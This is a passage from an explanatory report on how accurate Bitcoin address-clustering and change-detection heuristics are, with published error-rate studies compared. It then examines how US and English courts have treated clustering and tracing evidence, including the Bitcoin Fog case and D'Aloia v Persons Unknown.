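A much-cited earlier result looks more favorable to the common-input heuristic. For a master's thesis in 2015, Jonas Nick exploited a flaw in BitcoinJ, a program used in lightweight wallets. Instead of storing the ledger, these wallets send other computers a filter that matches their own addresses and is supposed to obscure which ones they are. The flaw let Nick recover the addresses of 37,585 wallets. According to Fröwis and his co-authors in *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations*, he found that common input alone could link an average of 69.34% of a wallet's addresses.

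Nick's figure is close to the recall of 0.71 that Müller and colleagues found, but it measures the share of addresses linked, while theirs measures the share of address pairs. If 69% of a wallet's addresses are in one cluster and each of the rest is in a cluster of its own, the heuristic has linked only about 48% of the pairs. Nick's figure also doesn't account for false merges, and it covers people who used one kind of wallet software in 2015. It is decent evidence that ordinary users of that time did little to keep their addresses from being linked.

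Harrigan and Fretter had no ground truth, so they studied why the heuristic is so useful. Two reasons are that people reuse addresses and that wallets often combine money from several addresses when they don't need to. Services do both on a large scale, which produces what they call super-clusters. In early 2016 they counted 1,955 clusters with between 1,000 and 10 million addresses each. These held 16% of all addresses but had created 23% of all transaction outputs. An analyst who can identify who controls the super-clusters therefore knows one party to a large share of all payments.

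This explanation also predicts where the heuristic will fail. Harrigan and Fretter noted that the exchange Coinbase was missing from many analyses of the ledger because it did not form a super-cluster covering its dealings with customers. A service that arranged its wallets this way would score close to zero in a test like that of Müller and colleagues, however many addresses it reported.

A false split of this kind can distort an investigation without implicating anyone. Services keep some money in online wallets for daily withdrawals and the rest in offline ones. Saggese and colleagues found that transfers between a provider's own wallets made up 6.7% of the transfers they examined but 41.1% of the value, or about $20.7 billion. They could recognise these transfers as internal because they had the registry. An analyst whose clustering missed the link between the wallets would have recorded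 them as payments to somebody else.

Address reuse, a habit that helps the heuristic, may be declining slightly. *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (Gong, Chow and Yiu, 2025) found that annual address reuse rose in the early years, settled at around 10% from 2014, and was at its lowest in 2023, the last year examined.

### Checking change guesses against later payments

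A change guess is harder to test than a common-input link, because the payer's wallet is often the only record of which output was the change. Möser and Narayanan noticed that payers sometimes reveal the change output in a later transaction. Suppose a friend sends more money to A1 in the running example, and the payer spends it in one transaction with the 0.0999 at A3. Common input now groups A1 with A3, so A3 must have been the change in T1. The researchers searched the ledger up to June 2021 and found 53.41 million two-output transactions whose change had been revealed in this way.

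They then discarded about a third of the transactions. Some had both outputs in the payer's own cluster, which broke their assumption that one output is a payment and the other is change. Others involved the tangled cluster around Mt. Gox. The largest group was 15.17 million transactions whose change address was already known when the payment took place, so it didn't need to be guessed. The gambling site SatoshiDice alone made 5.77 million of these payments using 50 change addresses. The researchers trained their classifier on 80% of the remaining 35.26 million transactions and tested it on the other 20%.

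The classifier identified 82% of the change outputs and mistook 0.06% of the payments for change. A simple vote among the individual rules found 39% at about the same false positive rate. The researchers also tested the classifier on 11,196 ransom payments that another team had identified and on 268,774 payments between services with known names. For both sets they measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen change output higher than a randomly chosen payment. It was 0.996 for the ransom payments and 0.976 for the payments between services, and random guessing would give 0.5.

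These are strong results, but the ground truth comes from the common-input heuristic. If that heuristic wrongly groups two people, the test counts a wrong change guess that links them as correct. The sample also leans towards careless payers, since a payer who never reuses or combines addresses never reveals the change. The test therefore provides the least evidence about the people who take most care to hide their change. Of the transactions in the sample, 38.9% had three or more inputs, compared with 7.6% of the transactions whose change was still unknown.

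### Cluster collapse

Möser and Narayanan next applied their classifier to 310 million transactions whose change was unknown. They accepted a guess only when the classifier put its probability at 99% or more, which gave them 155.56 million change outputs. This threshold had a false positive rate of 0.044% on the test data. If that rate held for the new transactions, about 136,000 of the links were wrong, or fewer than one in a thousand.

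The largest cluster was nevertheless useless, because it contained 223.9 million addresses. The researchers had names for 273 clusters, mostly exchanges, gambling sites and similar services, and 113 of them were now part of it. Analysts call this cluster collapse.

One wrong guess about a payment from one exchange to another merges all the addresses of both exchanges into one cluster, and another wrong guess can add a third exchange. According to random network theory, if false links fell at random among 273 services, a large merged group would start to form at around 137 links, or one for every two services.

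To prevent false mergers, the researchers also used the classifier's predictions of which outputs were not change. When the classifier gave an output less than a 1% probability of being change, they treated it as a definite payment and forbade any merger between the payer's cluster and the recipient's. Customers of two big exchanges pay each other constantly, so even if the classifier misclassifies one of these payments, many others will block the merger. The rule prevented 413,608 mergers, some of which would probably have been correct. Only seven cases remained in which two of the named clusters had merged.

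| Clustering method | False positive rate | Mergers among the 273 named clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 0.044% | 113 clusters fused into one |
| Blocking | 0.044% | 7 mergers |
| Blocking, looser threshold | 0.1% | 12 mergers |
| Blocking, looser still | 1% | 60 mergers |

A false positive rate of 1% is far too high for this purpose. The freshness rule that Meiklejohn and colleagues published in 2013 did worse when Möser and Narayanan applied it without the manual corrections its inventors had recommended. It put 177 of the named clusters into one group of 298.4 million addresses.

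Blocking protects large services much better than it protects individuals. Two exchanges have many payments between them that can show a guess is wrong, but when someone has bought from a shop only once, the only payment between them is the one the classifier misread. In at least 90% of the mergers that Möser and Narayanan made, the smaller cluster had sent at most one transaction, so in nearly all of them nothing else on the ledger would expose a mistake. Harrigan and Fretter's warning sign, a sudden merger of two large clusters, would not reveal these mistakes either.

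### The test that Chainalysis supplied

*How to Peel a Million* reports the lowest published error rate for any change heuristic, 0.02%. For ground truth, Chainalysis gave Kappos and his colleagues 241 addresses, each from a cluster it had manually verified as belonging to a single service, typically by asking the service. It also gave them 20,016 coinjoins to provide clusters that the common-input heuristic was certain to get wrong.

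To make the two groups comparable in size and period, the researchers dropped the smallest clusters, then the 108 largest genuine ones, then genuine ones from years that the coinjoins did not cover. This left 60 genuine and 60 false clusters, none with more than 3,415 addresses and all active at some point between April 2017 and April 2021. The genuine clusters were all services, not private individuals.

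The new heuristic first identifies patterns in a cluster's transactions, such as the usual position of the change output, the address types and the transactions' settings. It then follows a peel chain forward for as long as exactly one output fits those patterns. The researchers ran it from each of the 60 genuine clusters and checked every transaction it added against Reactor, counting an error whenever Reactor had tagged the transaction as somebody else's.

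The first version had a false discovery rate of 0.62%. The researchers found that most of its mistakes came from following an output into a transaction with several inputs that belonged to a bigger cluster. They added a condition that excluded such steps, and the rate fell to 0.02%. The next-best heuristic, from a 2017 paper by Dmitry Ermilov and two co-authors, had a rate of 12.7%. Three others had much higher rates: 48.7% for a 2018 rule that also excluded coinjoins, 51.64% for the 2013 rule of Meiklejohn and colleagues, and 64.19% for the 2013 rule of Androulaki and her co-authors.

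The ranking is probably right, because a rule that leads into a known stranger's transactions half the time is a bad rule however the links were scored. But 0.02% is best read as a lower limit, because the researchers scored a link as correct when Reactor had no tag for the transaction. If Reactor had tags for only one in ten of the strangers' transactions, the real rate would be about 0.2%.

The extra condition makes this problem worse. Services with large clusters are the most likely to have tags, and the condition stops the heuristic from stepping into large clusters. It removes real errors, but it may also remove the steps at which an error would have been visible. The researchers also chose the condition after looking at mistakes in the same 60 clusters they then used to measure the improved rate, so testing it on new clusters would have been fairer.

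One test applied the heuristic to 177 addresses linked to 52 families of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If the heuristic had made false links, some of these families should have merged. Only two did, Dharma and Phobos, which other researchers already suspected of having the same operators. This is reassuring, although small chains with few connections to one another have little opportunity to merge.

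The paper also tested the common-input heuristic by checking whether software could tell the genuine clusters from the ones built on coinjoins. BlockSci, a widely used research program, classified 12 of the 60 false clusters as genuine, and the team's own classifier did so for six. Filtering out coinjoins is therefore worth doing, but a cluster that gets through the filter can still contain one.

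Kappos and his colleagues then tried to trace a withdrawal from Sterlingov's account at Mt. Gox to a deposit at Bitcoin Fog in 2011. When they worked forward from the withdrawal, the heuristic with the 0.02% error rate stopped working after one hop, because both outputs fitted the pattern equally well. The older rules would have failed too, since neither address had been used before. When the researchers worked backwards from the deposit, they reached the withdrawal in seven hops.

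They warned that tracing backwards is more error-prone because it follows several possible sources at each step. In 2011, all transactions also looked alike in the features the method uses, so it could have continued backwards indefinitely without detecting a change of owner. They were more confident about this trail because the paths from the last three deposits all led back to one output. That may well be a good argument, but it applies to only one trail, and the 0.02% figure does not support it.

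### Labelled pairs and simulated users

Schnoering and colleagues published a less favourable result in September 2026. They started with about 100,000 addresses already labelled with the names of organisations and picked 500 transactions that each involved at least two of them. They applied a combination of heuristics to the surrounding transactions and checked whether it had correctly joined or separated pairs of labelled addresses. The outcomes, as shares of all pairs, were as follows:

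| | Heuristics joined them | Heuristics kept them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner | 42.6% | 15.8% |
| Different owners | 22.7% | 18.9% |

Of the pairs that the heuristics joined, 35% had different owners. Averaging the heuristics' success rates on same-owner and different-owner pairs gives a score of 59.2%, where random guessing would score 50%. The researchers also rebuilt Möser and Narayanan's method for blocking doubtful mergers, which scored 57.6%, no better than leaving the clusters alone. Their own method uses a neural network to find weakly connected parts of a cluster and split them off. It cut the wrongly joined pairs from 22.7% to 8.8% of the total and raised the score to 67.6%, but it also separated more addresses that belonged together.

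The test shows that the rules, applied together, are poor at separating organisations that do business with each other. The one-third error rate does not apply to all the links in a typical cluster, because each pair came from the neighbourhood of a single transaction, often one between two organisations, and a heuristic is most likely to confuse such neighbours. Since the researchers applied several rules together, it is also unclear how many of the errors came from common input and how many from change guesses.

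The researchers ran a separate test on 500 coinjoins, in which every input should have a different owner. Heuristics without any safeguard got every pair wrong, as they were bound to. The result is a fair measure of what an analyst risks by not checking for coinjoins, but it is not an error rate for ordinary payments.

Gong and colleagues wrote a simulator that records who owns every address, which gave them ground truth for testing the heuristics. In it, 50 or 100 users, each starting with 1,000 bitcoin, make between 5,000 and 20,000 transactions. The numbers of inputs and outputs follow the real ledger up to the end of 2023. Across six runs, applying the common-input heuristic and then a freshness rule for change gave an average error rate of 64.68%.

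That figure compares each user's true cluster with the clusters that the heuristics found, which is different from counting the share of wrong links. It also depends heavily on choices made in the simulator. Some simulated transactions can take inputs from several users, which breaks the common-input assumption. The error rate therefore partly reflects how often the program generates such transactions, and nobody knows how often real users make them. The clusters of a hundred users who trade only with each other will also merge much faster than those of the millions of users on the real ledger. Matching the real distribution of inputs and outputs resolves neither problem, because that distribution contains no information about ownership.

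The simulation is more useful for comparing rules under identical conditions. The error rate fell when the researchers added their own change rule, which applies only if all the outputs are fresh and exactly one has the same address format as the inputs. They accept that a precise error rate for the real ledger "cannot currently be established".

### Shrinking the list of owners

Some studies report how far a heuristic reduces the number of apparent owners, a figure that can be mistaken for accuracy. Schnoering and colleagues proposed one such measure, the clustering ratio, in their 2024 paper, and an earlier team had used a similar address reduction ratio. These ratios are attractive because anyone can calculate them from the ledger without ground truth.

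In the running example, common input alone leaves three groups, counting S as its own group. Adding a change guess reduces them to two whether the guess is right or wrong, so the ratio is the same even though the right guess gives a perfect clustering and the wrong one links the shop to its customer. A rule that put every address on the ledger into a single cluster would get the best possible score, so a method that wrongly merges more and more clusters appears to be improving.

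The 2024 paper presents the ratio only as a measure of reduction, and describes the choice of a heuristic as resting primarily on "conviction" because ground truth is lacking. Gong and colleagues also doubt that reduction rates and cluster sizes show whether a heuristic is accurate.

### How errors add up along a trail

Measured error rates can replace the 1% assumed earlier for each step of a peel chain. If errors are independent and occur at a rate p per step, the probability of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the false discovery rates from *How to Peel a Million*, and to the rate, which would be 0.2%, if Reactor recognised one stranger in ten.

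| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.62% | 6% | 46% |
| 12.7% | 74% | almost certain |

Over a hundred steps, a per-step error rate of 0.02% would leave a trail that is very probably sound, while a rate of 0.2% would break almost one trail in five. An investigator can't tell from the data behind the published figure which rate applies.

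Errors at successive steps are probably not independent, because a cause that operates at one step tends to operate at the next. Most of the mistakes in the first version of the Kappos heuristic came from one situation, and a single extra condition removed every known error from eight of the ten worst clusters. In an extreme case, a rule would always fail on 12.7% of services and never on the others, giving an average error rate of 12.7%. If each ten-step trail stayed within one service, only 12.7% of trails would contain an error, compared with 74% if errors were independent, but every step in those trails would be wrong.

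If error rates differ between trails, fewer trails generally contain a mistake than if every trail had the same error rate, with the same overall average, but those that do tend to contain more mistakes. The independence formula then overstates the risk for a typical trail and badly understates it for a few. An investigator would need to know which kind of trail they have. The published averages come from ordinary services running regular software, and a money launderer may not behave like one.

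The formula also treats all errors alike, although an early error does much more damage than a late one. If the analyst guesses wrong at step 3 of a 100-step trail, the next 97 guesses may all be correct and their regular pattern may look convincing, but they will trace a stranger's payments.

### What each heuristic's record supports

| Study | Ground truth | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
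| Nick (2015) | 37,585 wallets exposed by a software flaw | Common input links 69% of a wallet's addresses | Leaves out false merges |
| Möser and Narayanan | 35.26 million transactions whose change later came to light | 82% of change found at a 0.06% false positive rate | Relies on common input being right |
| *How to Peel a Million* | 60 service clusters and tags from Chainalysis | 0.02% false discovery rate; next-best rule 12.7% | Untagged links count as correct |
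| Gong and colleagues | Simulated users | 64.68% average error | Depends on the simulator's design |
| Müller and colleagues | Addresses reported by law | No mergers and recall 0.71 on reported addresses; precision 0.36 and recall 0.44 on full clusters | Owners of unreported addresses unknown |
| Schnoering and colleagues (2026) | Named organisations in 500 transactions | 35% of joined pairs wrong | Only close neighbours tested |

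There is solid evidence that the common-input heuristic misses a good part of most wallets and nearly all of some services, so an address's absence from a cluster is weak evidence that it belongs to somebody else. False merges are less well understood. The known causes are coinjoins, imported keys and services that sign for other people, and an analyst can look for each of them. Where none is present, it is still very reasonable to assume one signer. But the low precision that Müller and colleagues found has no settled explanation, and it would be rash to call false merges rare until somebody identifies the owners of those unreported addresses.

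Change heuristics vary too much to judge as a group. Their published false discovery rates range from 0.02% to 64% on the same 60 clusters. The freshness rules of 2013 are no longer fit for unsupervised use. Rules that learn a particular wallet's habits, and give no answer when two outputs fit, are far better, but how much better is uncertain because the two most favourable tests rely on the common-input heuristic and on Chainalysis's own tags.

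Even for a single rule, the error rate depends on the mix of address pairs tested. In the 2026 test by Schnoering and colleagues, the heuristics joined 73% of the same-owner pairs and 55% of the different-owner pairs. With the mix in that sample, 65% of the joined pairs were correct. If nine in ten pairs had belonged to the same owner, and the heuristics had joined each kind at the same rates, 92% of the joined pairs would have been correct. A sample of addresses from inside one well-known service also has a high share of same-owner pairs, which is one reason the 99.9146% from the Bitcoin Fog trial and the 0.36 from Müller and colleagues do not contradict each other.

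Müller and colleagues conclude that prosecutors and judges must allow for differences between metrics and between services, whether they use a cluster to justify a suspicion, to seize funds or to prove guilt. An expert can give an error rate for clustering only for a particular rule, applied to a particular kind of wallet in a particular period. None of these studies provides an error rate for the wallet of a private person who takes some care.

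## How courts have treated clustering and tracing evidence

Courts have had to rule on clustering evidence without knowing how often clustering is wrong. In the most detailed ruling, Judge Moss let the jury in the Bitcoin Fog case hear Reactor's results largely because other evidence agreed with them. Whether that was a good enough reason depends on what the other evidence confirmed.

### The American test for expert evidence

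In US federal courts, the judge decides whether an expert's evidence is sound enough for a jury to hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on enough facts, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. Judges treat these four Daubert factors as a guide and may weigh them as they see fit.

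A December 2023 amendment tightened the rule. According to Schwinger, the committee that drafted it thought many courts had been letting juries decide questions that judges should have settled. The judge must now find it more likely than not that the testimony meets every requirement, and each opinion must stay within what the method can support. The committee wrote in an accompanying note that the judge should receive an estimate of the method's error rate "where possible".

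Those two words matter a lot for clustering. Moss received no estimate because Chainalysis had never compiled one, but a stricter judge could have replied that an estimate was possible using the exchanges' answers to subpoenas.

"More likely than not" describes the judge's confidence in the method, not in the defendant's guilt. A judge who thinks a method is only slightly more likely than not to be reliable can let the jury hear the evidence, and the jurors then decide how much weight to give it. So a ruling that clustering evidence is admissible does not mean it is accurate enough to convict anyone.

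### Moss's ruling of 29 February 2024

Agents arrested Sterlingov at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to launder money, money laundering, running an unlicensed money transmitting business and, under local Washington law, transmitting money without a licence. Their experts used the cluster of more than 900,000 addresses to calculate how much money had passed between the mixer and darknet markets.

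The defence asked Moss to exclude all this evidence, arguing that nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor's methods or reported its false positive rate. After several hearings, he ruled from the bench that the evidence was admissible, and he explained why in a written opinion on 29 February 2024.

Moss was satisfied that Reactor had been adequately tested because experts on both sides had largely reproduced its clusters, but results from a faulty clustering rule can also be reproduced.

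On peer review, the judge pointed to what Schwinger quotes as "widespread academic approval" of the common-input heuristic, though the defence had mainly attacked the behavioural rules. On general acceptance, he relied on how widely police and businesses use blockchain tracing, called Reactor an industry standard and, Schwartz reports, also cited academic approval. Under Daubert, general acceptance means acceptance in the scientific community, which does not obviously include the police.

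The error rate was the difficult factor. Moss accepted that there was no recorded rate but held that this did not bar the evidence. He relied instead on payments that undercover agents had sent through the mixer, and on the results of a competitor's software and the defence expert's own analysis, both of which roughly matched Reactor's. He described any errors as "likely immaterial", which Schwartz thought another judge might not accept.

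The phrase is easier to defend than it sounds because of how the clusters were used. In a separate ruling, extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*, Moss understood both sides to agree that the finer details of the behavioural rules had no bearing on whether Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog. The details affected the estimate of how much of the mixer's business came from darknet markets, and the defence's own expert seemed to concede that the share was substantial. If 1% of the 900,000 addresses belonged to unrelated people and carried an average amount of money, the government's figure of $78 million from darknet markets would be off by less than a million dollars. An error of that size would be very unlikely to change a juror's verdict.

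A large false merge could have mattered more, because a behavioural rule that swept a second service into the cluster might have badly inflated the total. The government's own announcements used the totals loosely. In the subheading of *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia said Sterlingov had laundered "hundreds of millions" in criminal proceeds, but the text beneath put the sum laundered for darknet drug dealers at tens of millions. The larger figure is close to the mixer's whole turnover, which included money from customers nobody had accused of anything.

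In other cases the same tolerance for error would be dangerous. If the only thing connecting a defendant with a theft is that a program put the defendant's address in the thief's cluster, the whole case could rest on one wrong link, and a low average error rate would not make that error immaterial. Moss did not have to decide a case like that, so his opinion is weaker support for using a cluster to identify a culprit than for using one to add up a service's business, although lawyers will surely cite it for both.

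The evidence has also changed since he wrote. The least favorable measurements of clustering, by Müller and colleagues and by Schnoering and colleagues, date from 2026. A judge who asks today for an error rate "where possible" could receive several. The parties would then argue about which one applies to the addresses in the case, which would be better than arguing about Bisbee's experience.

### Rules that only the lawyers could see

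In 2023 the defence proposed an expert, Bryan Bishop, to examine Reactor's source code. Moss ordered the government and Chainalysis to respond. Chainalysis, which was not a party to the case, resisted and submitted a draft order that would have restricted how anyone handled the code.

A separate dispute concerned the behavioural rules. At Moss's urging, Chainalysis wrote a fuller description of them for the defence in September 2023. The description explained exactly how the program implements and weighs each rule, and included what the government called "kickouts", the behaviour that leads Chainalysis to leave an address out of a cluster. The government agreed that Sterlingov's lawyers and their experts could read the description if the experts signed a protective order, but it did not want Sterlingov himself to read it.

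Moss sided with the government and explained why with an invented example, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy. In it, police can recognise one gang of bank robbers because it always opens a new account within 48 hours of a robbery and stops making deposits 12 hours after it, while a second gang uses 24 hours and 6 hours. Everyone may know that the police look at timing, but if the exact numbers got out, both gangs would change their habits. The government told Moss that Chainalysis still used the rules in important criminal and national security cases, and that a redacted version would contain almost nothing useful.

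Sterlingov's lawyers objected that the request treated him as guilty, since only a guilty man would use the rules to hide money. Moss replied that courts already keep classified documents from defendants who are presumed innocent, and that a grand jury had found probable cause to charge Sterlingov. He also asked what Sterlingov could contribute by reading the rules himself, and offered to hear the answer in private. The lawyers claimed only a general right to see everything, and admitted they were not sure they would use the material in cross-examination.

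The decision seems reasonable on those facts, because an expert could understand the document better than Sterlingov could. A defendant who had written their own wallet software would have a stronger claim, since they might notice that a kickout should have excluded their address.

The secrecy also prevents independent researchers from testing the rules, so the rules have no peer review and no independently measured error rate. The government has a good reason for the secrecy, but as long as it continues, those two Daubert questions will remain unanswered in every case that uses the rules.

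### The verdict and the appeal

The jury convicted Sterlingov on every count in March 2024. In the Justice Department's announcement, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco praised the team for "painstakingly tracing bitcoin through the blockchain". When Moss admitted the evidence, he had instead stressed that Reactor was only one part of a case that also included forum posts, IP addresses, materials found in Sterlingov's possession and tracing by hand.

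Only some of that other evidence supported the clustering. The undercover payments confirmed, in a small way, that Reactor had grouped the mixer's addresses correctly. The login records concerned who ran the mixer, and they would have been just as strong or as weak if Reactor had got half of the addresses wrong. Corroboration can make up for an unknown error rate only when both pieces of evidence bear on the same question. Strong proof that Sterlingov was the operator would make his conviction safer, but would hardly show that Reactor is reliable, which the judge has to consider separately under Rule 702.

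On appeal, Sterlingov argued that prosecutors had not tied him to any crime in Washington and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). Dreid (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial* that the judges seemed undecided after the May 2026 hearing.

L33tz and Baydakova describe a login pattern that the prosecutor called "sandwiching": somebody used one IP address to sign in to Sterlingov's own account, then to an account tied to Bitcoin Fog, then to Sterlingov's again. One of the judges doubted this evidence because no witness had given the odds that the overlap happened by chance. The judge added that the Daubert test exists to keep out conclusions with no such basis.

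A witness could have estimated roughly how often such timing occurs by chance. Suppose the address belonged to a VPN, as the defence maintained, and four other customers of the payment company each signed in through it once that day, at random times. The chance that at least one signed in within a minute before or after a particular login is about 1 in 180. With 49 such customers, it is about 1 in 15. A sandwich would be rarer than a single login that close, and the same pair of accounts appearing together on several days would be rarer still. The prosecution may well have been right, but the strength of the inference depends on how many people shared the address, and nobody had told the jury that number.

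The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld Sterlingov's conviction on 25 September 2026 (No. 24-3161). It held that the government had adequately tied his conduct to Washington and, in Law360's words, had introduced "sufficiently reliable forensic evidence to link him to" the mixer.

That finding concerns the link between a man and a service, which the logins and the domain purchase were meant to prove. It gives no error rate for clustering. Under the Supreme Court's 1997 decision in General Electric v. Joiner, appeals courts also review trial judges' rulings on expert testimony mainly for abuse of discretion. An affirmance therefore allows later judges to admit this kind of evidence but does not require them to. A judge who hears a better-prepared defence and sees the 2026 measurements could reasonably exclude it.

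### What the other American rulings decided

Schwinger sees a growing body of case law that accepts blockchain analysis as reliable, but that support looks weaker given what the experts in each case were trying to prove.

*United States v. Crater* (First Circuit, 2024) involved blockchain evidence but not clustering. Randall Crater had promoted a cryptocurrency called My Big Coin, and a CipherTrace investigator testified that it was not on any public blockchain. Crater objected that she had no computer science degree and that the trial judge had held no Daubert hearing. The appeals court responded that her professional experience was enough, that a judge need not hold such a hearing, and that Crater had not identified any error in her facts or methods.

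That last point could matter for clustering. A defendant who wants a judge to look closely at an expert's method has to say what is wrong with it, which is hard when the method is a company's confidential rule.

In SEC v. Balina, a 2023 case in Texas, a business school professor used Ethereum records to work out whether the defendant had controlled an investment pool. The judge let him testify, partly because nobody disputed which address was the defendant's. That meant nobody had to infer who owned the address, and the ledger reliably shows that a transfer took place.

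In United States v. Arcaro (2024), victims of BitConnect, a fraudulent investment scheme, sought compensation. FBI agents sought ground truth directly by asking each victim to prove that they had sent money to BitConnect from a wallet they controlled. The judge accepted the results because no one had validly objected.

The one expert whom a judge excluded, in SEC v. Terraform Labs (2023), could not name a blockchain tool that he had used in his career, had not analysed the data himself, and did not know the qualifications or methods of the consultants who had. The judge excluded him for these failings and did not object to blockchain analysis as such. The ruling suggests that it is useful to ask any witness who presents a cluster which of its links they checked themselves.

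The Bitcoin Fog case was the only one in which the court examined clustering itself. In the others, the court decided questions about a witness or about undisputed records.

Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* describes a Manhattan trial in September 2026, in which prosecutors accused a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland of exploiting bugs in Uranium Finance, an exchange that runs on software without a central operator. His lawyer told the jury that the government would not be able to show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". Clustering cannot answer this defence, because even a perfect cluster shows only that one party held a set of keys. To name the person who used them on a given day, the prosecution needs a device, a witness or an account opened with an identity document.

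The committee responsible for the federal rules has also considered a proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, which would apply the Rule 702 test to machine-generated output that a party offers without an expert witness. The rule would not have affected the Sterlingov case, since Scholl and Bisbee both testified, but it would apply if a prosecutor gave the jury a printed Reactor graph without calling anyone to explain it.

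### Which coins went where

The best-known failure of blockchain evidence in an English court involved tracing funds, not grouping addresses. In D'Aloia v Persons Unknown, decided by the High Court of England and Wales in September 2024, Fabrizio D'Aloia had lost cryptocurrency worth about £2.5 million to a fraud. He sued, among others, Bitkub, a Thai exchange where he believed some of his USDT, a token its issuer pegs to the dollar, had ended up. The judge accepted that USDT is property and that in law an owner can trace it into a mixture with other people's money. But he found the tracing by D'Aloia's expert unreliable, partly because the expert had not applied one method consistently, and the claim against Bitkub failed.

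Suppose a thief pays 300 USDT stolen from a victim into an empty wallet, and then 700 USDT arrives from other people. The wallet sends 500 USDT to an exchange and then 500 to a private buyer. How much of the victim's money did the exchange receive?

| Convention | Stolen USDT at the exchange | Stolen USDT with the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 300 | 0 |
| Last in, first out | 0 | 300 |
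| In proportion | 150 | 150 |

In this example, the victim's claim against the exchange is worth 300, 150 or nothing depending on the convention used, even if everyone agrees on the four transfers and who owns each wallet. USDT units in one balance are interchangeable, so no observation could show which left first. The law has to choose a convention, and the expert has to apply it consistently. An expert who switches conventions along the trail can trace the money almost anywhere.

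Whether the same party controls A1 and A2 is a question of fact, which a seized wallet file can settle. A clustering rule can therefore have an error rate, but "first in, first out" cannot, because it is a choice about how to share out a loss. A court can still check whether the expert applied that convention consistently and whether the result is possible. For example, if the wallet had been completely emptied and then refilled with other people's money before it paid the exchange, the exchange could not have received the victim's coins from it under any sensible convention.

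Corroboration also helps with only one of the two kinds of problem. A login record or a confession can support the claim that a certain person controls an address, but it cannot show which 300 of 1,000 identical tokens went to an exchange. D'Aloia had to prove his case only on the balance of probabilities, a far lower standard than a criminal court applies, and he still lost because other evidence could not show where his tokens went.

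Some trails raise doubts about both ownership and tracing. In the Bitcoin Fog case, there was doubt about whether the 36 bitcoin were still Sterlingov's after they left Mt. Gox. If they then mixed with other funds, it was also unclear which coins moved on. An expert who reports a single confidence level for a whole trail hides the difference between these two doubts.

### What a cluster can support at each stage

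Courts require very different amounts of proof at different stages of a case, so clustering evidence that justifies opening an investigation can fall far short of proving the case.

Blockchain analysis first came before American judges in applications for search warrants. Schwinger notes that a warrant requires only probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. He quotes a 2015 appeals court opinion saying the court had never required warrant applications to meet the Daubert standard for expert testimony. A clustering result may therefore support a search warrant even if it would be inadmissible at trial.

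United States v. Gratkowski, decided by the Fifth Circuit in 2020, is an example of clustering evidence used well. Agents used an outside service to identify the cluster of addresses that received payments for a website distributing child abuse material. They subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for records of customers who had paid those addresses, and the records identified Gratkowski. They then searched his house with a warrant and found a hard drive containing the material, and he admitted being a customer, so the case no longer depended on the cluster.

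In 2022, two years before the D'Aloia trial, another High Court judge found that D'Aloia had a good arguable case and granted an injunction over the stolen assets. That test does not require a claimant to have a better than even chance of winning. At trial the standard was higher, the other side had its own expert, and the tracing evidence failed.

| Stage | What the party must show | What a cluster can contribute |
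|---|---|---|
| Subpoena to an exchange | That the records are relevant | Enough by itself, and the records then test it |
| Search warrant or arrest (US) | A fair probability | Often enough, if the analyst has checked for coinjoins |
| Freezing order (England) | A good arguable case and a real risk that the assets will disappear | Often enough for a temporary order that the holder can contest |
| Civil judgment | More likely than not | Can prove who controls an address, but not which mixed coins are whose |
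| Conviction | Every element beyond reasonable doubt | Can show how much a service handled; can identify a culprit only together with independent evidence |

Courts generally decline to express these standards as percentages, but rough numbers help to show how far apart they are. A case often needs three links to hold: the address belongs to the cluster, the cluster belongs to the suspect, and the money had not changed hands on the way. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9^3, or 73%, which would meet every standard in the table but the last. At 99% each, the chance is 97%, and roughly one such defendant in 33 would still be innocent if there were no other evidence.

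In the 2026 test by Schnoering and colleagues, about 65% of the pairs that heuristics had joined had the same owner. The figure comes from a hard sample, and a good investigator would do better. Taken at face value, though, it would meet the standard for a search and perhaps for a civil judgment. An innocent person whose address lies close to a criminal's could therefore lose access to their money or have their home searched, even if everyone followed the rules.

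A search also tests the cluster that led to it, because finding a wallet with the right keys confirms the link. Finding nothing should count against the rule that made the link, but such failures tend to stay in closed case files.

### Hiding and framing

None of the reported disputes in these cases depended on a claim that someone had altered a trail to incriminate another person. Sterlingov's defence was that he had been a customer and that investigators had misread a genuine trail. D'Aloia's expert had to deal with money that thieves had mixed, but the mixing need not have been an attempt to implicate Bitkub.

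Moss came closest, because he thought seriously about how people react to the methods. He described tracing companies and their targets as playing cat and mouse, with coinjoins appearing and the companies then learning to detect them. But all his examples concern people who want to avoid being clustered. His bank robbers change their timing so that the police no longer recognise them. A robber who knew another gang's numbers could instead copy that gang, opening an account within 24 hours and stopping deposits after 6, so that the police looked for the wrong gang.

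The checks that satisfied Moss would not detect an imitation. When an undercover agent pays a service and the program recognises its addresses, that tests the program only on a service behaving as usual. Two experts who apply the same rules to an imitation will both accept it. A defendant who claimed to be the victim of an imitation would have to raise it under the last part of Rule 702, which requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case. To argue this precisely, the defence would need to know which habits the program had matched and which kickouts had failed to fire. Moss's order let lawyers and approved experts see that information, but not the defendant, the one person who knew which payments were genuine.

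## How a trail can be made to link the wrong addresses

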